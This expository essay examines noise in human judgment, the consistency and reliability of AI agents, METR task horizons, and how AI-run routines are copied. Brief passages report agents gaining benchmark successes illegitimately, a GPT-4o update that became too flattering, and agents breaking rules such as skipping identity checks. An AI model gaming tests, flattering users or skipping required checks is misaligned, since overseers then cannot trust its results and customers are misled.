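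| Prison sentence | Two judges | Difference of 3.5 years, where the average sentence was seven |
| Time needed for a programming task | One developer on two days | Average difference of 71% |
| Severity of a biopsy result | One pathologist twice | Correlation of .61 between the two ratings |

Kahneman's team helped the two firms run the audits. The employees worked alone on written files, whereas an underwriter might normally telephone the broker or ask a colleague, so the numbers may overstate the noise in what the firms actually sell. Noise also depends heavily on the job. Kahneman and colleagues regard bank and post-office clerks as nearly free of it because strict rules limit their discretion, and expert chess players and drivers as nearly free of it because they have practiced for years with immediate feedback.

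The article also includes an anecdote that fits Hannan and Freeman's selection mechanism almost exactly. A longtime customer of a financial firm accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices, received very different quotes, and took the business to a competitor. But most clients get only one quote and have nothing to compare it with, so selection against noisy judgment is probably weak even where the noise is large.

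### Bail judges and algorithms

An American judge at a bail hearing decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Under New York law, judges were supposed to base this decision on the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju et al., 2018) trained an algorithm to predict that risk, using roughly 750,000 cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. In a simulation, ranking defendants by predicted risk reduced failures to appear by about 25% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. The judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%.

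Any such comparison is seriously limited because researchers know what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge might jail someone whose record looks safe because he threatened a witness in the corridor. If the algorithm would have released him, the data can't show what harm he might have done. The simulation assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

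To rely less on this assumption, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes were all known, and let the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it was as strict as a stricter judge. The algorithm achieved the same reduction as the stricter judges while jailing only 48.2% as many additional people.

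Kleinberg and colleagues also repeated Goldberg's exercise in a modern form by training an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. From this, they concluded that a key problem was judges' tendency to treat uninformative details as informative.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who already had an algorithm's advice. A points system scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations, including more than half of those to detain. Some judges might have overridden the algorithm only because they preferred to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the near-random assignment of cases to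 judges to estimate what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

Judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% overrode it no more accurately than a coin toss. These judges gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing about a different defendant's arrest for a violent crime, so their decisions varied for reasons unrelated to the defendant being judged.

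These results depend on the method for estimating the missing outcomes. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. Their main estimate is much more precise because it extrapolates from the outcomes of defendants whom different judges released. They obtained similar results with several forms of extrapolation, which makes the conclusion credible, though one city's judges may not represent judges elsewhere. Judges there also generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn what the report left out.

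### Rare facts that a formula omits

Meehl himself supplied the standard objection to relying on a formula. If a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the prediction. The broken leg settles whether he will go, but the formula doesn't account for it because broken legs are too rare to appear in the data.

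People too often think they have found an exception that justifies overriding a formula. If an employee overrides it in 100 cases, ten because of a decisive fact and 90 because of a vague feeling, the 90 can easily do more harm than the ten do good. This seems to be what happened with most of the judges in the override study. The other 10% beat the algorithm, apparently by using relevant information it lacked. In a survey, the more successful judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

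An organization that could identify its best judges might therefore do better by letting only them override the formula. Identifying them would be hard, because the successful judges in the study resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience. The one notable difference was that fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

### How organizations reduce noise

A firm can reduce the noise in its employees' decisions by averaging several independent judgments. Averaging divides noise by the square root of the number of judgments, so two opinions reduce it by 29% and four reduce it by half. It does not remove any bias that the judges share, and the full reduction requires people to form their opinions separately. If a second doctor reads the first doctor's diagnosis before examining the patient, the hospital gets less benefit than it would from two independent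 opinions.

Rules can also make decisions more consistent. The United States introduced federal sentencing guidelines in 1987, partly because sentences differed so much between judges. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, estimated that the expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% before the guidelines to about 11% in the years after. A checklist can similarly improve consistency by making everyone consider the same facts. In an interview with UBS, Kahneman recommended assessing each attribute of a problem separately.

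Appeals are a less general remedy because somebody has to complain. An insurance customer may protest or go elsewhere if the premium is too high, but will sign if it is too low. An insurer that relied on complaints would therefore correct only overcharges, and would keep the customers it had undercharged.

Because these remedies exist, the audits may set too low a standard for AI. A fair comparison would be with a well-run human operation, including its second opinions, supervisors and costs. Still, organizations don't always use the remedies or know whether they work. According to the insurance trade magazine CLM, the insurer in Kahneman's audit believed it had enough supervision and checks to keep its assessments consistent.

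### From formulas to language models

The studies from Meehl to the bail judges tested fixed formulas. Even the algorithm in Kleinberg and colleagues' study, which was far more complex than a points table, always gave the same score to the same record once trained. A language model usually generates its answer by random sampling, so it may return different answers to the same file. Its answer may also change if someone rewords the file without altering the facts. The evidence that formulas outperform people therefore cannot establish that language models do, because the models may lack the consistency that gave Goldberg's formulas their advantage.

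Language models are also likely to take over work where formulas were never practical. Kahneman and colleagues note that a rule may not be feasible when the inputs are idiosyncratic or hard to code, or when the decision involves negotiation. A language model can read a policyholder's rambling letter, which no points table could take as input. A firm could use the model only to extract facts from the letter, then calculate the price with a fixed formula. The calculation would be consistent, but the price could still vary if the model extracted different facts on different runs.

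Few studies so far have directly compared language models with professionals on identical cases. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The case varied in whether the lower court had followed precedent and whether the defendant was described sympathetically. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas the reverse was true of the judges. This suggests that the model was less susceptible to one legally irrelevant influence. The comparison did not measure noise, because each judge decided only one version of the case, once.

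A proper test would resemble the insurance audit. Researchers would give the same files to 50 underwriters and to 50 separate runs of a model, then repeat this a few weeks later with some of the files reworded. They would measure the differences between pairs of answers the same way for both, and compare the average answers with what the policies eventually cost the insurer. A model whose answers typically differed by 20% would be useless for payroll, but it would be far more consistent than the underwriters in the audit, and worth using if its average price was about right.

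## How consistent are AI agents when they repeat the same task?

A language model may quote different prices for the same insurance application, partly because its output is deliberately randomized. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random, with likelier tokens picked more often. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero the software always picks the likeliest token, so the same input should produce the same text every time.

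Even with random sampling turned off, a language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces this remaining variation to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. A language model performs a huge number of additions for every token. The discrepancies are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and that changes the text that follows.

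Thinking Machines, an AI company, found that the order of the additions changes with the size of the batch, the group of customthe requests that a provider processes together. The graphics chip's programs divide up the additions differently for small and large batches to keep all the chip's cores busy. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which no customer can see or control. Engineers had often blamed the changing order on the cores themselves, which work in parallel and may finish in any order, but Thinking Machines found that this plays no part when a language model generates text.

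The company asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. When the engineers rewrote the programs so that they added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

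The fix makes the model slower. In a test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after one improvement. The improved version therefore took about 60% longer than the ordinary software, although the engineers had not tried hard to make it fast. A payroll bureau might accept that delay. But the fix only guarantees the same output for exactly the same input on the same chips and software, so a customer who rewords a request may get a different answer. A deterministic agent could also repeat a mistake, such as refusing the same valid refund every time.

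### Outcome consistency and repeated success

Two texts can differ and both be right, as "Queens" and "New York City" are. For most operations it matters more whether the task succeeds each time. Outcome consistency is how far an agent succeeds every time or fails every time on repeated runs of the same task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for one task is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

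A task's consistency score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. An agent's score is the average over its tasks.

Two hypothetical agents both succeed 90% of the time on average. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, so it scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. The steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, so it scores 1.

A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs of a task succeed. The more common pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. The erratic agent's pass^k is 0.9^k, while the steady agent's pass^k, averaged across its tasks, stays at 90% for any k.

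| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |
| At least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) | 99.999% | 90% |
| All five runs succeed (pass^5) | 59% | 90% |
| All 20 runs succeed (pass^20) | 12% | 90% |

The steady agent is usually easier to manage. If it fails on every refund that involves a gift card, the firm can send those refunds to an employee. The erratic agent's failures follow no pattern, so the firm would have to check all of its work. However, retrying would usually fix the erratic agent's failures but never the steady agent's.

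### Fifteen models on two sets of tasks

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In tau-bench, the agent handles airline customer service, talking to simulated customers and issuing refunds or changing bookings. Other researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26.

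Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed that setting. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They then used another language model to look for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check. They calculated twelve metrics in four dimensions from the results.

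| Dimension | What it covers | Trend in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome, similar actions and similar cost on repeated runs | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Same success rate after tool failures, format changes and rewording | Near the maximum for failures and formats; uneven for rewording |
| Predictability | Calibration: stated confidence matches the success rate. Discrimination: confidence is higher for successes than for failures | Calibration clearly better; discrimination generally better on tau-bench but not on GAIA |
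| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how harmful the violations are | Far fewer violations |

Rabanser and colleagues averaged the first three dimensions into an overall reliability score. They left out safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months, the score rose only slightly, while accuracy rose a great deal. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and showed almost no improvement on GAIA.

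An agent that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a supervisor decide which 10% of its work to check. That requires discrimination, which means reporting higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Better calibration without better discrimination therefore does little to reduce how much work a firm has to review.

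The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. This matters to an auditor, who would have to follow a different path through each case, though it may not matter to the customer. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

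These results come from the conference version of the paper. An earlier preprint wrongly gave an outcome consistency score of zero to any task with both successes and failures, so an agent that succeeded four times in five scored the same as one that succeeded two times in five. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public leaderboard, explains the correction. It also describes three ways agents could get GAIA's answers, including from copies online, until the team closed these leaks.

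The corrected scores look somewhat better than "little improvement." On the leaderboard, the four most accurate agents have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87, while ten of the other eleven score 0.73 or less. A score of 0.85 could mean that an agent succeeds half the time on 15% of tasks and gets the same result every time on the rest, which would be a lot of unpredictability for a customer service desk.

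These scores are hard to compare because they depend partly on accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs can't score below 0.64, whereas one that succeeds on half can score zero. An agent can score well by failing consistently, and the least accurate one, with a success rate of 16.7%, scores 0.80. Five runs are also too few to reveal all the inconsistency. The erratic agent's true score is 0.64, but it would average about 0.71 in five-run tests because it would sometimes succeed all five times by luck.

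Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several other limitations. Their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They tested only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) per benchmark, and another might give quite different results. The language model used to judge safety can be wrong, and the choice of metrics is partly subjective. Testing at temperature zero may overestimate the consistency a firm would get, since some agents are most accurate at a higher setting. The newest models on the tracker include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so its findings don't cover later ones such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

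A deeper objection is that reliability might stop being a separate problem once accuracy is high enough. In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan answer that high-stakes autonomous work would first need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course for it. They concede that a straight-line projection of their trend would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. This is plausible, but their tests could not establish it.

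### Success rates on longer tasks

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relates an agent's chance of success to the length of the task. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, run an agent on the tasks, and fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons describe how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended.

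Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons from METR's data file as of October 2026. These are the four newest models in its table.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 6 |

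A manager who read only the 50% column might give Claude Opus 4.6 a day's work at a time, but its predicted chance of success is 80% only for tasks of about an hour. The figures are also very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. Only 31 of the set's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

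METR's other warnings mostly suggest that the horizons overstate what AI agents can do. The tasks are self-contained, come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a program can check. The human times come from people new to the project, who are slower than an employee who knows it. The horizon can also be much shorter in other fields, and METR (2026) found it 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the agent had obtained them illegitimately.

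METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its set in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand but fits the earlier trend.

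A bank or a hospital would want a much higher success rate than 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. We can estimate it with a model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Ord assumed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human-equivalent work. Its chance of success then halves with each additional 50% horizon, like the quantity of a radioactive substance. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

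chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

Solving for t gives a horizon of T × log₂(1/r) at a success rate of r. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. For Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours implies a 99% horizon of 15 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 90 seconds. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes.

Even these estimates may be too long. The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 5.6 hours for Mythos Preview, while METR's figure is 3.1 hours. Under the same model, METR's figure implies a 99% horizon of about eight minutes.

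One reason for the mismatch is that tasks of equal length are not equally hard. When METR ran GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had the same constant hazard, nearly all of them would have had mixed results. With a mixture of easy and hard tasks, the average success rate falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as the death rate did in the earlier example of fragile and robust firms.

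The mismatch could also come from poor estimates of how long tasks take. METR (2026) suggests that correcting these estimates might lower the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though it can't rule out much larger or smaller changes. With both corrections, the ratio for Mythos Preview would drop from 5.6 to about 3.3, close to the 3.1 that Ord's model predicts. His model is therefore reasonable for a rough estimate, which puts the 99% horizon at probably minutes rather than hours.

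METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates. If a 99% horizon of 15 minutes doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in 20 months. So today's short 99% horizon is weak evidence about what agents will be able to do in 2028.

Progress on real work may be slower than progress on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing certain kinds of code. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80% success grew much more slowly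 from June to October than METR's trend implies. He seems right about the level of performance, since agents that fail on most two-to-four-hour tasks are far behind their scores on METR's set. But the success rate on these tasks doubled in seven months, so progress has not stalled.

### Reliable processes from unreliable steps

Ord's model assumes that nobody notices a mistake in time to correct it. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding checks, and a firm can do the same with an agent. If an agent completes each step of a 20-step process correctly 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. If a program could detect every error and let the agent retry each failed step once, 99.75% of the steps would come out right, and the whole process would succeed 95% of the time. Allowing a second retry would raise the process's success rate to 99.75%.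 The retries would add only about 5% to the work.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move would spoil the solution. The researchers made each move a separate task, ran it several times, and accepted an answer only when it led every other answer by a set number of votes. They also threw out replies that were too long or badly formatted. The system completed the puzzle without an error. However, the researchers supplied the method for solving it, and every move had exactly one right answer, whereas few business processes can be divided into steps like that.

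Conventional code can also handle the steps that need no judgment. Rabanser and colleagues found that the most common rule violations on tau-bench were incorrect charges and refunds. An ordinary program could look up what the customer paid and block any refund larger than that. They tested agents without such a program, so their results may understate how reliable a well-designed process would be.

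How well these methods work depends mainly on how good the check is. If the check in the 20-step process missed one error in ten, the process would succeed only 90% of the time, however many retries the firm allowed. A check that uses another copy of the same model may miss the same errors the first copy makes. Retries also help only if the agent's results vary between runs. They would do nothing for the one-third of METR's tasks on which GPT-5 always failed, and a fully deterministic agent given the same input would repeat its mistake. The check also has to come before the action takes effect, because a firm can't retry a payment that has already reached the wrong account.

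Some work is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems and that its staff found none of the designs useful. A program can confirm that a refund matches a receipt, but METR's researchers had to judge the designs themselves. A firm that relied on retries for such work would need a person to judge each attempt before using it, so the operation would no longer be autonomous.

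## Can an AI-run routine be copied exactly?

Reproducibility concerns the routine, and an agent that gives different answers on different runs may still be following the same routine, with the same model, instructions and tools each time. *Dual demands attention and organizational learning* distinguishes temporal replication, which keeps a routine going at an existing site, from spatial replication, which recreates it at a new one. Hannan and Freeman define reproducibility as having nearly the same structure today as yesterday, which covers only temporal replication. Spatial replication matters for selection too, because a successful routine that nobody can copy disappears with the firm that invented it. Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz's Critique*, points out that organizational ecology never explained how one organization's solutions pass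 to the next, although the theory presumes that they do.

### Why human routines copy badly

Nelson and Winter treated replication as a normal way for a successful firm to grow, but in their account routines are hard to copy because much of the knowledge in them is tacit. A baker who judges dough by its feel can't send that judgment to a second bakery, so she has to train someone there or go herself.

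Causal ambiguity adds to the difficulty, because even people who can describe everything they do may not know which parts produce the result. The bakery may owe its success to the flour, the oven or the chatty cashier, so if the owner buys a different oven for the second shop, she risks losing what made the first one succeed.

*Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) describes a firm that creates and refines a business model, then stabilizes it and copies it on a large scale. Ideally, the firm would copy the Arrow core, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow. *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) defines this as essentially the full and correct specification of what can be replicated in the business and where it would work best. No firm has such a specification, so firms copy a template that approximates it, usually a site that already works.

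Intel, the chip maker, responded to causal ambiguity by copying nearly everything. In the 1980s, the percentage of its chips that worked fell predictably whenever it moved a new technology from development into a factory. Intel (1998) reports that this drop disappeared under a policy called Copy Exactly, in which it reproduces the development plant's equipment, plumbing, clean room, suppliers and training methods. In STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk at Stanford, an Intel executive says the company copies even the paint and the tiles. He says the policy "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they would like to adjust the machines locally. The evidence that it works comes mostly from Intel, and one analyst told China Daily (2006) that nobody had shown scientifically that it gave the company an advantage.

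In *Growing through copying*, Szulanski and Jensen (2008) measured what happens when people adapt a template early. They studied Mail Boxes Etc., an American chain of business-service shops, in 23 countries. In each country, one licensee bought the right to build a network of shops and received a 52-week plan with 335 steps. According to BYU News' *When innovation hurts*, licensees who followed an extra 10% of the steps opened 20 more shops over eight years. A licensee who followed the whole plan opened 163 more than the average licensee, who followed about half.

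The Austrian licensee decided at the start that his market was different and recruited better-educated franchisees, who wanted higher returns than the business could pay. His network grew slowly. The Canadian licensee also doubted the plan, but he copied it for four years before changing anything and built the chain's second-largest network. These are correlations, and some licensees may have changed the plan because their markets were already difficult. After eight years, the advantage of copying faded and local tastes mattered more.

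Accurate copying may also affect whether a site survives. *Reproducing Knowledge*, by Winter, Szulanski and colleagues, examined this in a franchise of nearly 2,500 outlets. Only 111 closed between 1991 and 2001, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Replicate Success*, so the evidence on survival is based on few closures. *The Replication Dilemma Unravelled* (D'Adderio, 2014) cites the published study for the conclusion that changing a complex and poorly understood formula can harm performance.

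D'Adderio spent three years studying how an American manufacturer copied its production of a large computer server to a factory in Britain. Managers wanted a "mirror image" of the American process because they feared that small differences would have large effects, and they knew that failures would be easier to diagnose in a faithful copy. But the American site had never fully standardized its own process, so engineers had to watch the work, write it down step by step and build a shared computer model before anyone could reproduce it. Once the British factory was in production, the emphasis shifted from matching the template to improving it, and staff began to talk about drift and gaps between the sites.

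### What an AI-run routine consists of

An AI-run routine consists of files and relationships, and computers can copy only the files exactly. The table uses the example of an agent that handles refunds for a chain of shops.

| Component | In the refund example | Can the firm copy it bit for bit? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | The language model | Yes, if the firm has the file, as with an open model. A customer of a hosted model can only send it requests. |
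| System prompt (the standing instructions) | "Refuse refunds after 60 days" | Yes |
| Tools | Programs that look up orders and make payments | The firm's own code, yes; the outside services it calls, no |
| Permissions | A spending limit and access to a bank account | The settings, yes, but each site may need its own accounts and passwords |
| Retrieved data | The refund policy and the customer's orders | A snapshot, yes; live records keep changing |
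| Accumulated memory | The agent's notes on earlier cases | Yes, but the copies diverge as soon as they start work |
| People and firms around it | Staff who take the difficult cases, the courier, the bank | No |

The chips and software that run the model are also part of the routine, since they can change the model's output even when every file is identical. For most operations, this matters much less than the last row. If a retailer copies its refund agent to a new country but the local staff take a day longer than the old staff to answer the agent's questions, customers will get a different service.

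### The case for exact copying

A firm can copy a file without understanding it. The weights of a language model contain a great deal of knowledge that nobody can write down, so in one sense they are as tacit as the baker's feel for dough, but a computer can duplicate them completely. Causal ambiguity also does less harm when copying everything takes no more work than copying the important parts. An AI-run firm can copy most of its routine with one command, while Intel had to match paint and plumbing by hand because it couldn't tell what mattered.

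Exact files also make faults easier to find. If the agent in one shop starts refusing valid refunds, software can compare its prompt, tools and settings with those of a working copy and list every difference in seconds. The firm can also test a new copy on thousands of old cases before it serves customers, which a franchise can't do with a newly hired manager.

Dwarkesh Patel takes the idea much further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), imagining AI systems that can do nearly any human job. A company could copy its best engineer, including the engineer's judgment and tacit knowledge, as many times as it had computers to run the copies. It could also copy a team that worked well together, or a manager, so that the same mind reviewed every product. Patel quotes the essayist Gwern Branwen, who asks why exceptional corporations don't clone themselves until their descendants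 own every industry. Branwen's answer is that corporations are made of people, and people can't be copied. A firm made of software could copy itself, and Patel expects selection among such firms to be much faster.

Exact copying would supply the inheritance that Dollimore finds missing from organizational ecology. But selection also needs variation, which perfect copies lack. A firm with a thousand identical branches learns nothing from comparing them, and the branches may share the same faults. The firm would have to introduce differences on purpose, for example by testing a new prompt in 20 branches. Patel is writing about future systems, and he is only 25% sure that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

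Today's agents allow a more modest test. In *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents wrote software together and proposed rules when their work went wrong, such as requiring a review before any agent changed code that others relied on. The researchers then gave a fixed package of these rules to new agents with empty memories, working on a different product. They used one model and ran each condition 30 times.

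| What the new agents received | Correct behavior of the software they wrote |
|---|---|
| No rules | 25.4% |
| The rules as text | 34.6% |
| The same text, with software that also applied the rules | 41.2% |

The package passed useful experience to agents that had never had it, something human firms struggle to do when staff leave. But the text was the same in the last two conditions, so a firm that copied only its written instructions would have lost much of the benefit. The result concerns software development, and even the best group's software was wrong more often than right.

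### Changes by the supplier

A firm that rents its model can copy only the model's name, and the supplier decides which version that name refers to. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. A person would have ignored the marks, but software that expected bare code would have stopped working.

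Suppliers also change how a model talks to users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, found that the model had become too flattering, and withdrew the update within days. A test of factual accuracy might not have detected the change, but it would have mattered to a company using the model for customer service.

Customers can avoid many silent updates by requesting a dated version of a model, which the supplier promises not to alter. This works only until the supplier retires that version. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It also pledged in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. But a customer whose refund agent depended on a retired model still can't run that model.

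An open model solves this problem because a firm can keep using the downloaded weights for decades. But the firm then has to maintain its own computers or find a host, and it misses the improvements its rivals get from newer models. Suppliers have since replaced the models in the 2023 and 2025 examples, so the examples are better evidence of how drift happens than of how often it happens now.

### Diverging memories and different sites

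Memory causes drift even if the supplier changes nothing. Suppose a retailer installs the same refund agent in 50 shops and lets each copy keep notes. The copy in a ski resort learns that customers who return boots usually want another size, while the copy in a university town learns to treat returns in the last week of term as suspicious. After a year, the firm has 50 different routines that nobody designed.

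Du and colleagues' teams of agents changed quickly in this way. In 60 runs with two models, the agents proposed 497 rules, and 280 of them, nearly five per run, came into sustained use. Copying only the original installation would have lost these rules.

The retailer could erase the notes every night, which would keep the copies identical but prevent them from learning. It could instead combine the notes and send the result to every shop. Dwarkesh Patel expects future firms to do something similar, with a central AI that absorbs what its copies learn and then produces new copies. This would be an advantage over human organizations, but someone or something would still have to decide which lessons apply everywhere. For example, treating late returns with suspicion might make sense in the university town but insult customers at the ski resort.

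A firm that copies an AI-run routine to a new site must choose, as a franchisee does, between copying the template precisely and adapting it to the place. Winter and Szulanski call this the "replication dilemma". *Transferring Routines Across Multiple Boundaries* describes their advice as suppressing adaptation until the exact copy works, though researchers in the same field accept that some settings don't allow this. For example, a refund agent can't wait to adapt if following American rules would be illegal in the new country. Because AI-run routines are easy to copy, the firm can more easily start with a faithful template, but it still has to discover which differences between sites matter.

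### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it made an error while copying a program, and the losses that followed on August 1 nearly destroyed it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, reconstructed the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

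Knight used an automatic router that split customers' large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The router's servers still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

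In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the servers to prepare for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the order marker that had once activated that function. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

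On August 1, the seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the marker started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. The router produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and a $3.15 billion short position in others, and lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began to run Power Peg too, because incoming orders still carried the marker. Restoring the old software did not restore the old routine, because the routine had also depended on what the orders contained.

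The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported that the losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy. Its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, eleven months later. The SEC did not attribute the merger to the error, but a firm in that condition was unlikely to stay independent. In Hannan and Freeman's terms, Knight lost the resources it needed to survive because its routine was not the same on every server.

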